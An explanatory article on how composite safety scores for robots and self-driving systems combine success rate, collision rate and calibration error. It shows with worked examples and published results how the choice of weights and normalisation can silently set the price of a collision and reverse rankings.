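# Composite safety scores under distribution shift: why averaging success, collisions and miscalibration can mislead

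## What do success, collisions and calibration error measure, and how are they combined?

A composite safety score is a single number that summarises several measurements of how a robot, driving system or other automated agent behaved in tests. Developers often compute such scores under distribution shift, meaning that the test conditions differ from those in which the system learned. The scores discussed here combine the success rate (how often the system finishes its task), the collision rate (how often it hits something) and the calibration error (how far its stated confidence differs from its actual record). Each measurement is fairly easy to interpret alone, but their average is not, partly because research groups use the same names for somewhat different quantities.

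### Episodes and kinds of shift

Testers count in episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task, from a fresh starting position until the system succeeds, fails or runs out of time. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal across a 12-by-12-metre area where 20 people walk, with a limit of 50 seconds per episode. They ran 1,250 test episodes in each of four conditions. Pedestrians behaved as they had in training in one condition (in-distribution) and differently in the other three (out-of-distribution). In the crossing condition, streams of people cut across the robot's route from both sides at about 1.8 metres per second, compared with roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in training. In the merging condition, people converged on a narrow stretch of the route. In the last condition, three quarters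 of the pedestrians sped up partway through the episode.

| Pedestrian behaviour | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 97.76% | 2.24% | 0.00% |
| Crossing flow | 77.68% | 21.36% | 0.96% |
| Merging flow | 84.80% | 13.28% | 1.92% |
| Changing speed | 75.44% | 24.32% | 0.24% |

The robot had the same training in all four rows, but it collided six to eleven times as often when the people around it moved in unfamiliar ways.

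Other things can change besides people's behaviour. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) sort shifts by which part of the interaction between agent and surroundings changes. A new layout alters the state in which an episode begins, such as where the furniture stands or where the robot starts. A change of appearance, such as a noisier camera, alters what the sensors deliver from the same scene. A change of dynamics alters what follows from an action, as when a wet floor lengthens the stopping distance. From the robot's point of view, the faster pedestrians are also a change of dynamics, because other people are part of its surroundings and move by their own rules. The taxonomy also covers changes inside the machine, such as when engineers compress its software to fit a cheaper processor. For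 robot arms that follow written instructions, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) includes changes to the instruction itself.

A changing scene counts as a distribution shift only if the process that generates it changes. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, and a shift would occur if random moves replaced that rule. They also found that the ranking of learning methods varied with the component that had changed, and that no method was best in every case, so good results under new lighting are weak evidence of how a method will perform on a slippery floor.

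### Success and collisions

The success rate (SR) is the share of episodes in which the system completed its task, whether or not it hit anything. The collision rate (CR) is the share of episodes with at least one collision. Some authors divide by timesteps or actions instead, which can change the rate considerably. Safe success is the share of episodes in which the system completed its task without a collision.

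An episode can count toward both SR and CR. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms that work among obstacles, reports both rates for π0.5, a general-purpose robot-control model. On tasks that chain two to four skills, the arm collided in 32% of episodes. It collided and failed in 23% of all episodes, and collided but still finished the task in 9%, which SR counts as full successes.

In the crowd-navigation test, by contrast, the three outcomes add up to 100% in every condition, so an episode with a collision never counts as a success. The success rate that Li and colleagues report is therefore safe success, as the term is used above. This difference in definition changes what a composite score rewards.

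### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the system's own estimate of the probability that it will succeed in a given episode. Robots do not usually provide this estimate, so researchers have to construct one. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Some of these models choose each movement from a set of discrete options and assign a probability to every option. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen options and, in most of their experiments, used the average from before the robot's first action, when a warning is most useful. Because these probabilities are for the next movement rather than the outcome of the task, Zollo and Zemel treat the average as a stand-in and test how well it works.

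Other models produce continuous motions without such probabilities. For these, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate estimator. It measures how closely the robot's internal representation of the situation resembles those from successful demonstrations, then converts that measure into a probability using a small set of episodes with known outcomes. Confidence therefore often comes from a component added to the robot, and a poor calibration figure may reflect that component more than the driving or grasping.

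A system has good calibration when its confidence agrees with the observed frequency of success. If C is the confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, perfect calibration means that

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value of c.

Among the episodes in which the robot reports 80%, it should succeed in 80%. No tester can check this for every value, since few episodes share exactly the same confidence. The usual workaround is to sort the N episodes by confidence, cut them into M groups, or bins, and compare average confidence with the success rate inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

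ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |SRₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of episodes in bin m, SRₘ their success rate and confₘ their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

Suppose an imaginary robot completes the following ten episodes.

| Episode | Confidence | Reached the goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | no | no |
| 3 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.7 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.7 | yes | no |
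| 6 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| 7 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 8 | 0.9 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.9 | yes | no |
| 10 | 1.0 | yes | no |

Episodes 1 to 5 form the low-confidence bin. Their average confidence is 0.60 and the robot succeeded in two of the five, a rate of 0.40, so the gap is 0.20. Episodes 6 to 10 have an average confidence of 0.90 and a success rate of 0.80, a gap of 0.10. Each bin holds half the episodes:

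ECE = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15

The robot was overconfident in both bins. If it had been overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, the absolute values would have kept the two errors from cancelling. Two bins of five episodes are far too few for a real test; Zollo and Zemel used 12 bins for 500 episodes. Even with enough data, ECE has weaknesses as a measure of useful confidence.

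### From three measurements to one

The simplest way to combine the three is a weighted average. Collisions and calibration error are bad, so they enter as one minus their value:

S = w₁·SR + w₂·(1 − CR) + w₃·(1 − ECE), with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

S runs from 0 to 1 and is the plain average when each weight is one third. The imaginary robot has an SR of 0.60, a CR of 0.30 and an ECE of 0.15, so its plain average is (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.85) / 3, or about 0.72. Its safe success is only 0.50, but the formula doesn't include safe success.

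Each term measures something the others miss. In episodes 2 and 8 the robot failed without touching anything, which lowers SR but doesn't change CR. In episode 7 it collided but still succeeded, which affects only CR. Calibration matters when someone has to decide whether to trust the robot. Huang and colleagues tested one such use on 300 simulated episodes by letting an expert controller briefly take over in the 10% of episodes that looked riskiest. Success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, while random takeovers in 9% of episodes gave 89.7%. (They picked the risky episodes from complete recordings, so a live system might do less well.) That experiment used only the order of the confidence values. A fixed rule such as "call a human below 80%" also needs the values themselves to be right, which is what calibration describes.

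Putting the terms in one sum already has consequences that are easy to overlook. Take a test like the crowd-navigation one, in which every collision counts as a failure. Writing TR for the share of episodes that run out of time, SR equals 1 − CR − TR, and the formula becomes

S = (w₁ + w₂)·(1 − CR) − w₁·TR + w₃·(1 − ECE).

Collisions now count in two of the three terms, so with equal weights a collision lowers the score twice as much as a timeout, even though the formula has no explicit factor of two. The calibration term can also change S without any change in how the robot moves. Huang and colleagues compared two existing ways of extracting confidence from the same robot model before it moved, at the same success rate of 77.7%, and found calibration errors of 0.21 and 0.04. In a plain average, switching from the worse method to the better one would add almost 0.06 to S.

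People still want a single number, because leaderboards have to rank systems and three separate measures rarely give the same ranking. Developers also have to choose between versions of their own system. *LaViPlan* (2025), on path planning for self-driving cars, used a composite "safety score" on unfamiliar road scenes to compare three training mixes of easy and hard examples. Under its "balanced" weights the mixes scored 0.58, 0.64 and 0.45, and the best mix had seven easy examples to three hard ones. On familiar scenes, a six-to-four mix had done best on ordinary measures of path error. A team's choice of which model to continue with can therefore depend on the composite.

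Release decisions also create demand for a single score, since a rule like "ship it if the score exceeds 0.9" needs one. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which deals with language models and not robots, observes that governance frameworks increasingly cite evaluations as a basis for deployment but often leave unclear what makes an evaluation valid for a particular claim. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action, treats evaluation as the test of a specific claim instead of "a search for a model-wide safety score". Its example is the claim that a model's forecasts of pedestrian positions are calibrated over three seconds on city routes held back from training. A reader can check that claim, but it is less obvious how to check an S of 0.72.

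In practice, researchers tend to report these measures separately rather than average them. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports task success and collisions in one table and calibration in another. Over 600 simulated episodes, the full system succeeded in 62% and collided in 3%, compared with 54% and 18% for the unassisted robot. Its ECE was 0.04, but this was calculated for predicted collisions rather than predicted success, so it would not fit into S as defined above. The paper also reports how often the system rejected a proposed action or fell back on a safe stop, so that the downside of caution is not "hidden inside a headline number".

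*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), lists success rate, collision rate and ECE, but none of the composite scores it includes combines the three. It lists ECE under uncertainty and leaves it out of its summary table of safety metrics. One of the composites is a weighted sum of separate scores for perception, planning and execution. Another subtracts weighted costs, such as collision damage and delay, from the revenue a completed task earns.

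Other published composites usually cover only some of the three parts. *VRBench* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models direct robot arms, scales a task score by how accurately the arm can follow the proposed motion and whether it would hit anything in the scene, which cuts the mean from 63.88 to 37.70 out of 100. The driving benchmark nuPlan, as *PC-Diffuser* (2026) describes it, takes a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar qualities, then zeroes or halves it for violations such as an at-fault collision. LaViPlan's score averages three measures of contact with obstacles. Its "fail rate" is the share of planned paths that enter the box around an obstacle, whether or not they reach their destination.

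| Source | Task completion | Collisions | Calibration | One combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRBench | yes | yes | no | yes |
| nuPlan, as in PC-Diffuser | route progress | yes | no | yes |
| LaViPlan | no | yes | no | yes |
| RoboPRO | yes | yes | no | no |
| VLAConf | yes | no | yes | no |
| Zhong and colleagues | yes | yes | of predicted collisions | no |

The three-part average S is a model for analysis, because no standard benchmark appears to use exactly that formula. Evidence about how composite scores behave therefore has to come from published scores that include some of the same parts.

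## How many collisions can extra success buy, and who chose that price?

Any weighted average of success and collisions puts a price on a collision, whether or not its designers had one in mind. In the three-part average S, a rise in the collision rate lowers the score by w₂ times the rise, and a rise in the success rate lifts it by w₁ times the rise. The two changes cancel when

w₁ · ΔSR = w₂ · ΔCR, or ΔSR = (w₂ / w₁) · ΔCR.

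An extra w₂/w₁ percentage points of success therefore offset one more point of collisions. With equal weights, a robot that has ten more collisions and ten more successes over 1,000 episodes gets the same S. Lowering calibration error (ECE) by one point, or 0.01, offsets w₃/w₂ more points of collisions. With equal weights, cutting ECE from 0.15 to 0.05 offsets collisions in another 10% of episodes.

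With an averaged score, it takes as many extra successes to offset a robot's first collision in 1,000 episodes as its three-hundredth. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026), a review of indices of national wellbeing, calls averages of this kind "fully compensatory" because a gain in one component can offset any shortfall in another at a fixed rate. In the review's example, a country that scores 0.5 on both of two indicators gets the same average as one that scores 1.0 and 0.0.

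### Three imaginary robots

Suppose a team tests three robots in unfamiliar conditions and gives success, collisions and miscalibration equal weights. The third robot never moves and always reports 0% confidence.

| Robot | SR | CR | ECE | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Bold | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Motionless | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.667 |

The bold robot scores higher than the cautious one despite colliding six times as often. Over 1,000 episodes, it has 200 more successes and 100 more collisions. The score weights the two equally, so the bold robot gains twice as much from the extra successes as it loses from the extra collisions. It also gains from its better calibration. If its success rate and calibration stayed the same, it could collide in 27% of episodes before its score fell to the cautious robot's.

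A team that finds this unacceptable can raise the weight on collisions. The bold robot stays ahead as long as

0.20 · w₁ + 0.05 · w₃ > 0.10 · w₂, or w₂ < 2 · w₁ + 0.5 · w₃.

If success and calibration keep equal weights, collisions need more than 2.5 times the weight of either, or more than about 56% of the total. Doubling the collision weight is not enough, though few people who wanted safety to "count more" would guess that.

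Raising the collision weight at the expense of success can only help up to a point, because it also raises the score of the motionless robot. This robot has no collisions, and its calibration is perfect because it always predicts failure and always fails, so it scores w₂ + w₃. With equal weights, its S is 0.667, the same as a robot with an SR of 0.50, a CR of 0.20 and an ECE of 0.30, which finishes half its tasks.

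| Weights (SR / CR / ECE) | Cautious | Bold | Motionless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.810 | 0.860 | 0.667 |
| 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.778 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.929 | 0.874 | 0.900 |

In the last row, the cautious robot ranks first by a wide margin, but a robot that does nothing now outranks one that completes 80% of its tasks. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out this weakness of collision rates in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, which introduces a competition for simulating realistic road users. They note that standing still can reduce a collision rate to zero.

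### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, how much a collision lowers the score depends on the units as well as the weight, so equal weights don't make success, collisions and calibration equally important, though people usually read them that way. Suppose that every episode lasts 200 timesteps and that each collision takes up one of them. If the team divides collisions by timesteps instead of episodes, the bold robot's rate falls from 0.12 to 0.0006 and the cautious robot's from 0.02 to 0.0001. With the weights still at one third each, 100 extra collisions per 1,000 episodes now lower the score as much as losing half a success, where before they lowered it as much as losing 100 successes.

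Da Silva Vieira and colleagues divide the construction of a composite score into measurement, normalisation, weighting and aggregation, drawing on the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a guide to building indices that compare countries. A weight has no meaning apart from the measurement and normalisation that precede it. Rescaling each component to the range found among the tested systems, as many indices do, would again change how many collisions a given gain in success can offset.

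In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) argue that developers choose and present weights as measures of importance, although the ratio of two weights in a linear score is a rate of substitution between the components. They also compared stated weights with actual influence in six composite indicators, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the two rarely matched. They measured influence by each component's main effect, which is roughly the share of the variation in the final score that the component accounts for by itself.

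A component of a composite score can change a ranking only if systems differ on it, so its effective weight depends on its spread across systems as well as its stated weight. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), seven AI models ran a simulated online clothing shop. Business results made up 70% of the score, reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) 20%, and continuity (the share of working periods that the model attended) 10%. All seven models scored 1.000 on continuity, so it had no effect on their order. Business results account for about 87% of the 0.313-point gap between the first and last models, and reliability for about 13%.

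The same thing can easily happen to collisions. If a group of robots has success rates from 0.40 to 0.90 and collision rates from 0.01 to 0.04, then under equal weights, differences in success can change S by up to 0.167, while differences in collisions can change it by only 0.01. Success would almost entirely determine the ranking, even though the robot at 0.04 hits things four times as often as the robot at 0.01. A change in test conditions can widen or narrow these ranges, which changes the effective weights.

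Effective weights explain why a ranking came out as it did, but they are a poor guide to how many lost successes a collision should count for. A team could multiply the weight on collisions by 17 so that the two ranges matched, but one collision would then count as much as 17 lost successes. That may be right for a delivery robot among children and absurd for a gripper that brushes against a cardboard box. The spread of the tested robots' results has no bearing on whether the ratio is right.

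### When a sum is the right form

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the standard treatment of when a sum can represent someone's preferences. For three or more attributes, and under some technical conditions, an additive score exists only if the trade-offs the person accepts among any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. This property is called mutual preferential independence.

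Success, collisions and calibration probably fail this test, because the amount of success an operator should give up to cut ECE from 0.20 to 0.10 depends on the collision rate. If the robot never hits anything, a failed episode only wastes time, and a reliable warning of failure has modest value. If the robot collides in a fifth of its episodes, the warning may let someone step in before an injury, so the operator should be willing to give up more success for it. In the extreme case of the motionless robot, accurate confidence has very little value because the robot never does anything.

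S assumes linearity as well as additivity. Keeney and Raiffa's result allows each attribute to be transformed by a curve before the addition, so a rise in collisions from 0% to 1% could lower the score more than a rise from 20% to 21%. S adds the raw rates, so each one-point rise in collisions lowers the score by the same amount. This is plainly wrong for an operator who loses a permit after a few collisions or faces a rising insurance premium. It may be a fair approximation when all the systems have collision rates in a narrow range and each collision does similar, minor damage.

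### A published price list

Most composite scores leave their prices implicit. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky (2025), in *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation*, state theirs in a single line. They evaluated simulated sidewalk robots with a weighted score,

WS = SR − CR(adult) − 4 · CR(child) − 2 · CR(bicycle) − 0.5 · CR(static),

where the last term covers collisions with static obstacles such as walls. Success has a coefficient of one, so the other coefficients are prices in successes. Hitting an adult cancels one success and hitting a child cancels four. Calibration plays no part.

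Their own method, HMP-DRL, plans a route on a map and gives it to a learned controller as a series of checkpoints. They compared it with EB-CADRL, an earlier method that steers around people without such a route, on 1,000 test episodes with adults, children and cyclists who did not react to the robot. HMP-DRL scored 0.685 and EB-CADRL scored 0.4525. Because WS is a sum, the gap of 0.2325 is exactly the sum of the differences in its terms.

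| Component | EB-CADRL | HMP-DRL | Coefficient | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.649 | 0.836 | +1 | +0.187 |
| Hit an adult | 0.019 | 0.019 | −1 | 0 |
| Hit a child | 0.015 | 0.004 | −4 | +0.044 |
| Hit a bicycle | 0.047 | 0.044 | −2 | +0.006 |
| Hit a static obstacle | 0.047 | 0.056 | −0.5 | −0.0045 |

Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky introduce WS as a way to compare safety when collisions differ in severity, but 80% of the gain in WS came from robots reaching their goals more often, and 19% came from fewer collisions with children. In an easier test with one adult, one cyclist and one child, success accounted for 91% of the gain. Even if HMP-DRL had hit a child in 45 episodes per 1,000, three times as often as EB-CADRL, its WS would have been 0.521, still higher than EB-CADRL's.

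HMP-DRL had both the highest success rate and the lowest overall collision rate of the three methods tested (0.123, against 0.128 for EB-CADRL and 0.289 for an older method, SARL). It did worse than EB-CADRL only on static obstacles, and the coefficient on those would have to rise from 0.5 to more than 26 to put EB-CADRL ahead. HMP-DRL therefore ranks first under almost any reasonable coefficients, and decomposing the score affects only how to interpret the size of its lead. The test did not involve distribution shift, because the test maps were a random sample from the same city as the training maps, with the same kinds of simulated pedestrians.

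In another comparison from the same paper, the ranking does depend on the weights. To see what the checkpoints contributed, Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky trained a version of HMP-DRL without any reward for reaching them. On the same 1,000 episodes it hit a child 8 times, against 15 for EB-CADRL, but its WS was lower, at 0.432 against 0.4525. Its success rate was 3.4 points lower and it hit more bicycles, which outweighed the difference in collisions with children. The order would reverse if hitting a child offset about seven successes instead of four. With so few collisions, the difference between 8 and 15 may be due to chance, but a reader who saw only WS wouldn't know there was a trade-off between hitting fewer children and succeeding more often.

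The paper's training rewards used different weights. The robot received 3 points for reaching its goal and lost 1 for hitting a static obstacle, 1.5 for an adult, 2 for a bicycle and 2.5 for a child. A collision with a child therefore offset less than one success in training, compared with four in the evaluation. It was 2.5 times as bad as hitting a static obstacle in training and eight times as bad in the evaluation. These differences may be justified, since training rewards also have to help the robot learn. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky used WS not only to report results but also to choose, on separate validation episodes, which version of each method to test.

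### Who sets the weights

In the examples so far, the researchers who built each score also chose how many successes offset a collision. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky explain that they penalise collisions with more vulnerable people more heavily, and they invite others to adjust the coefficients to their own priorities. Their reason justifies the order of the coefficients but doesn't settle whether a collision with a child should offset four successes or forty.

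The weights in the Waymo challenge's score have changed while its name has stayed the same. Entrants simulate cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and the organisers score how closely the simulated behaviour matches recorded traffic on measures such as speed, distance to other objects, collisions and leaving the road. Montali and colleagues set the original weights by hand. "In the interest of promoting safety", they gave collisions and road departures twice the weight of each of the other seven measures, or 36% of the total between them. By 2025 each had a weight of 0.25, so together they made up half the total, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which notes that the metrics and weights change every year. The leaderboard on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page uses the 2025 version, which also added a measure of traffic-light violations.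 Yet *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) still applies the doubled weights and calls the result the "WOSAC realism meta score", after the challenge's initials, so two papers can report a score under the same name with different weights.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Among the early entries, JointMultiPath++ had a composite of 0.533 and CAD had 0.531. Their collision scores were almost equal, but CAD scored much higher on staying on the road (0.834 against 0.682) and lower on most of the measures of motion. If collisions and road departures each had a weight of 0.25 and the other seven measures shared the rest equally, CAD would lead by about 0.015.

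A higher weight on the "collision" component also promotes safety only if the component measures safety, but in this challenge it measures resemblance to the recorded traffic. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which measurement noise made a recorded vehicle appear to hit the edge of the road. A model that more often left the road matched this faulty record better, and could score higher than models that further training had taught to stay on the road. Doubling the component's weight would double the penalty for staying on the road in such a scene.

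Other fields have more formal ways to choose weights. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe interviews in which each participant gives a weight to every criterion, along with an optimistic and a pessimistic score for every option. The results are reported as ranges for each group, which shows where groups such as business owners and residents disagree. Participants can also rule out any option that fails a criterion they consider essential. For a delivery robot, the participants might include pedestrians and disability groups as well as the operator. Such interviews take a lot of effort and are hard to repeat consistently, and if they produce a weighted sum, it still trades one component for another at a fixed rate. The review notes that weighting methods in general change who decides without changing how far one component can compensate for another.

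Deriving the weights from the data avoids an argument over how to set them, but the resulting scores can still mislead. Under the "benefit of the doubt" method, each system receives the weights that make its own score as high as possible, provided that no system scores above one under those weights. The motionless robot would get a perfect score, with all its weight on collisions. Principal component analysis finds the combination of components along which systems differ most, so it gives high weights to components that vary a lot and move together. If collision rates were uniformly low, they would receive little weight.

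### Does the winner depend on the weights?

The choice of weights would matter less if most reasonable weights gave the same ranking. The published tests have given mixed results on whether they do. These tests cover language models and software agents rather than robots, but the arithmetic is the same.

Sha and Zhao's *BenchScope* (2026) examines a public leaderboard that averages six tests for 4,576 language models. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the model that led under equal weights lost first place. This happened more often the further the weights could move from equal. When the weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of trials. Under a moderate spread, with a typical weight within about 7 percentage points of the equal share of 17%, it changed in 19%. When every combination was equally likely, it changed in 38%, and 23 different models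 took first place at least once. When most of the weight usually fell on one or two tests, it changed in 63%. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics test.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues found much more stable rankings. They recalculated the shop results with more weight on reliability (50/40/10) and then with business results alone. The top four models and the last one kept their places under both weightings, and only two models in the middle swapped.

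Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, reached a similar result for 13 language models that used software tools to answer financial questions. Their score averages nine measures. They dropped each measure in turn, rebalanced groups of measures and replaced the mean with the median. None of these changes swapped more than one pair of neighbouring models in the ranking, and the top three stayed the same. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, was always at least 0.974.

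Much of the difference depends on whether the components rank the systems in the same order. If one system is at least as good as another on every component, no positive weights can put it behind. Nearly all the shop results are like this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first and Claude Opus 4.8 second on both business and reliability, and the next two models were also in the same order on both. Continuity was a tie, so no positive weights could have changed the first four places, and their order was certain to pass the stability test. Of the two models that swapped places, one had better business results and the other was more reliable.

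The human experts in the same study were more reliable than the top model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.944 against 0.852), but had slightly worse business results (0.599 against 0.614). The official weights put the humans ahead, 0.708 to 0.700, which supports the paper's statement that humans outscored every model. Scoring on business results alone would put the model ahead. The sensitivity test covered only the models, so it missed the comparison most sensitive to the weights.

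Sha and Zhao give a formula for how much a composite can reflect two components that disagree. Take two scores with the same spread across systems and a correlation of ρ. The best compromise is an equal-weight sum, and its correlation with each of them is

√((1 + ρ) / 2).

Two tests on the leaderboard correlate at 0.96, so a sum of them can correlate at 0.99 with each and loses little information. If two scores are unrelated, a sum can correlate at no more than 0.71 with both. In a subset of 188 well-known models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics test and a test of multi-step reasoning. That lowers the maximum to 0.42, so a ranking by their sum would be a rather poor measure of either ability.

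Conflict between components does not fully explain why the leader changed so often, since every pair of tests correlates positively across all 4,576 models. The number of models is probably part of the reason. With thousands of entries, the best few are likely to have similar scores, so a small change in weights can reorder them while barely changing the overall ranking. When Sha and Zhao removed one test that largely duplicated another, the leader fell to fourth, but nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten and Kendall's tau was 0.946. Random weights are also a harsher test than the handful of alternatives in the other two studies.

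The number of components also matters. In the financial benchmark, the weakest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, had perfect scores on both efficiency measures because it made very few tool calls and so wasted none. Those two measures, out of nine, would have needed about 93% of the total weight for it to overtake the leader. The motionless robot gets perfect scores in the same way, but on two of three components.

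When one robot system is simply more capable than another, as HMP-DRL was, it tends to do better on both success and collisions, so the weights hardly matter. When systems differ mainly in how much risk they take, success and collisions rise together, and the ranking depends on the weights. Developers can create this second situation by tuning a single model. *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports results from training one traffic model with four different collision penalties. Adding a penalty improved the model's collision score, but its predicted paths strayed further from those that real drivers had taken. If a team uses a composite score to choose among such versions, its choice depends mostly on how the score weights collisions against the other measures.

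## Can adding or removing another system change which one looks safer?

Adding or removing a system can change which of two others looks safer if the score rescales each component to the range found among the tested systems. Developers rescale, or normalise, components so that they can add measurements in different units. Domínguez-Torreiro (2023) lists the usual methods in *Step 4 Normalisation*, European Commission training material on composite indicators, and notes that they may lead to different rankings. In a safety score, the method also affects how many successes offset a collision, and with some methods, adding or removing a robot outside the comparison can change that number.

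### Two robots and a third

Suppose robot A finishes more tasks than robot B but also collides more often. Min-max normalisation gives the best tested system a 1 on each component and the worst a 0:

SR′ = (SR − min SR) / (max SR − min SR)

CR′ = (max CR − CR) / (max CR − min CR)

To keep the arithmetic short, the score here omits calibration and is the plain average of SR′ and CR′. The team first tests A and B alongside a weak robot, C.

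| Robot | SR | CR | SR′ | CR′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

B wins easily. Now the team drops C and adds a different weak robot, D.

| Robot | SR | CR | SR′ | CR′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.946 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.091 | 1.000 | 0.545 |
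| D | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A now wins by an even larger margin, though neither A nor B has changed. C and D are both worse than A and B on success and collisions, so nobody would choose either of them, but whether they are included determines whether A or B ranks first.

This happens because dividing by a range has the same effect as changing a weight. With equal stated weights, the number of successes that one collision offsets is the range of SR divided by the range of CR. That number is 7.5 (0.60 / 0.08) when the test includes C and about 0.2 (0.11 / 0.56) when it includes D. Per 100 episodes, A has ten more successes than B and six more collisions, so A wins whenever a collision offsets fewer than about 1.7 successes, as it does with D but not with C. If the team tests only A and B, they tie at 0.5, as any two systems do when each is better on one component. On raw rates,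 A leads B by 0.85 to 0.83 regardless of which other systems are tested.

Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, proves the general version. When the set of options changes, min-max normalization multiplies all the gaps on a criterion by the same factor, the old range divided by the new one. This preserves the order within each criterion, so a reversal can happen only if the factors differ between criteria. Under a weighted sum, a robot that is better than another on every component cannot fall behind it this way.

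Edalatpanah also tested how often reversals happen, using eight invented suppliers, five criteria and a more complex formula than an average. Adding a ninth supplier that was worse than all the others on every criterion reversed the order of three pairs. Removing any one of the original eight suppliers changed at least one range, but five of the eight removals reversed no pairs.

Reversals also occur in published results. *MRFlow* (Yang and Su, 2026) compares methods for predicting how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes, using an equal-weight average of four min-max-scaled measures. On one dataset, GEARS narrowly beats GenePert, 0.662 to 0.652. If the lowest-scoring method in the table were removed and the published raw measures rescaled, GenePert would beat GEARS, 0.519 to 0.362. Yang and Su's own method stays first either way because it is well ahead on most of the measures.

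Another of Yang and Su's tables compares simplified versions of their model. Recalculating the scores shows that they scaled two groups of rows in the table separately. A version with a key part removed scored 0.165, while one with that part reduced to its smallest size scored 0.000, even though the first was worse on all three raw measures. If they had scaled all the rows together, the second would have scored about 0.66.

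Operations researchers call such changes rank reversal, and they don't all regard it as a fault. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces the systematic study of it to Belton and Gear, who showed that adding an inferior or nearly identical option could reorder the others in a widely used decision method. Saaty and Vargas replied that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. That seems reasonable for some purposes, since a buyer who learns that much lower collision rates are achievable may start to demand them. But C and D do not show that anything better is possible, and a score meant to measure the safety of A should not depend on which poorly performing robots were tested with it.

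### Other ways to rescale

Six common choices differ in what they take as the reference point.

| Method | Scaled value of a measurement x | Can a third system change the order of two others? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | x, or 1 − x if lower is better | no |
| Fixed limits L and U | (x − L) / (U − L) | no |
| Min-max | (x − min) / (max − min) | yes |
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | yes |
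| Rank | position among the systems | yes |
| Ratio to a baseline | x / x₀ | only if it becomes the baseline |

For fixed limits, min-max and z-scores, a team reverses the sign or subtracts the result from one when a lower measurement is better.

Success rate, collision rate and ECE can be added without rescaling only because all three run from 0 to 1. Adding them assumes that a change of one percentage point matters equally on each, apart from the stated weights. Travel time and collision depth have no natural maximum, so they would have to be rescaled first.

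Min-max scaling treats the gap between the best and worst tested systems as equally important on every component. This works badly when systems barely differ. If every robot has the same collision rate, the formula divides by zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026), which scores how efficiently organisations spend money on AI, gives everyone 0.5 in that case, so the component doesn't affect the ranking under equal weights. But if one robot has one more collision in 1,000 episodes, its score drops to 0 and all the others rise to 1, so that one collision counts as much as the whole difference between the best and worst success rates.

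Z-scores measure how many standard deviations a system is from the average, so they treat one standard deviation of success as equal to one of collisions. In the example, a collision offsets 7.7 successes with C in the test and 0.2 with D, so the winner changes as it did under min-max. Every system affects the result, not only the best and worst, so one bad robot has less influence in a large test, but it still has some. In Domínguez-Torreiro's data on long-term unemployment in 27 countries, the average is 2.15% and the worst country has 7.7%. Under min-max, that country sets the zero point and the average score is 0.77. Under z-scores, its score is 3.5 standard deviations below the average, and it also increases the standard deviation used to scale the other countries.

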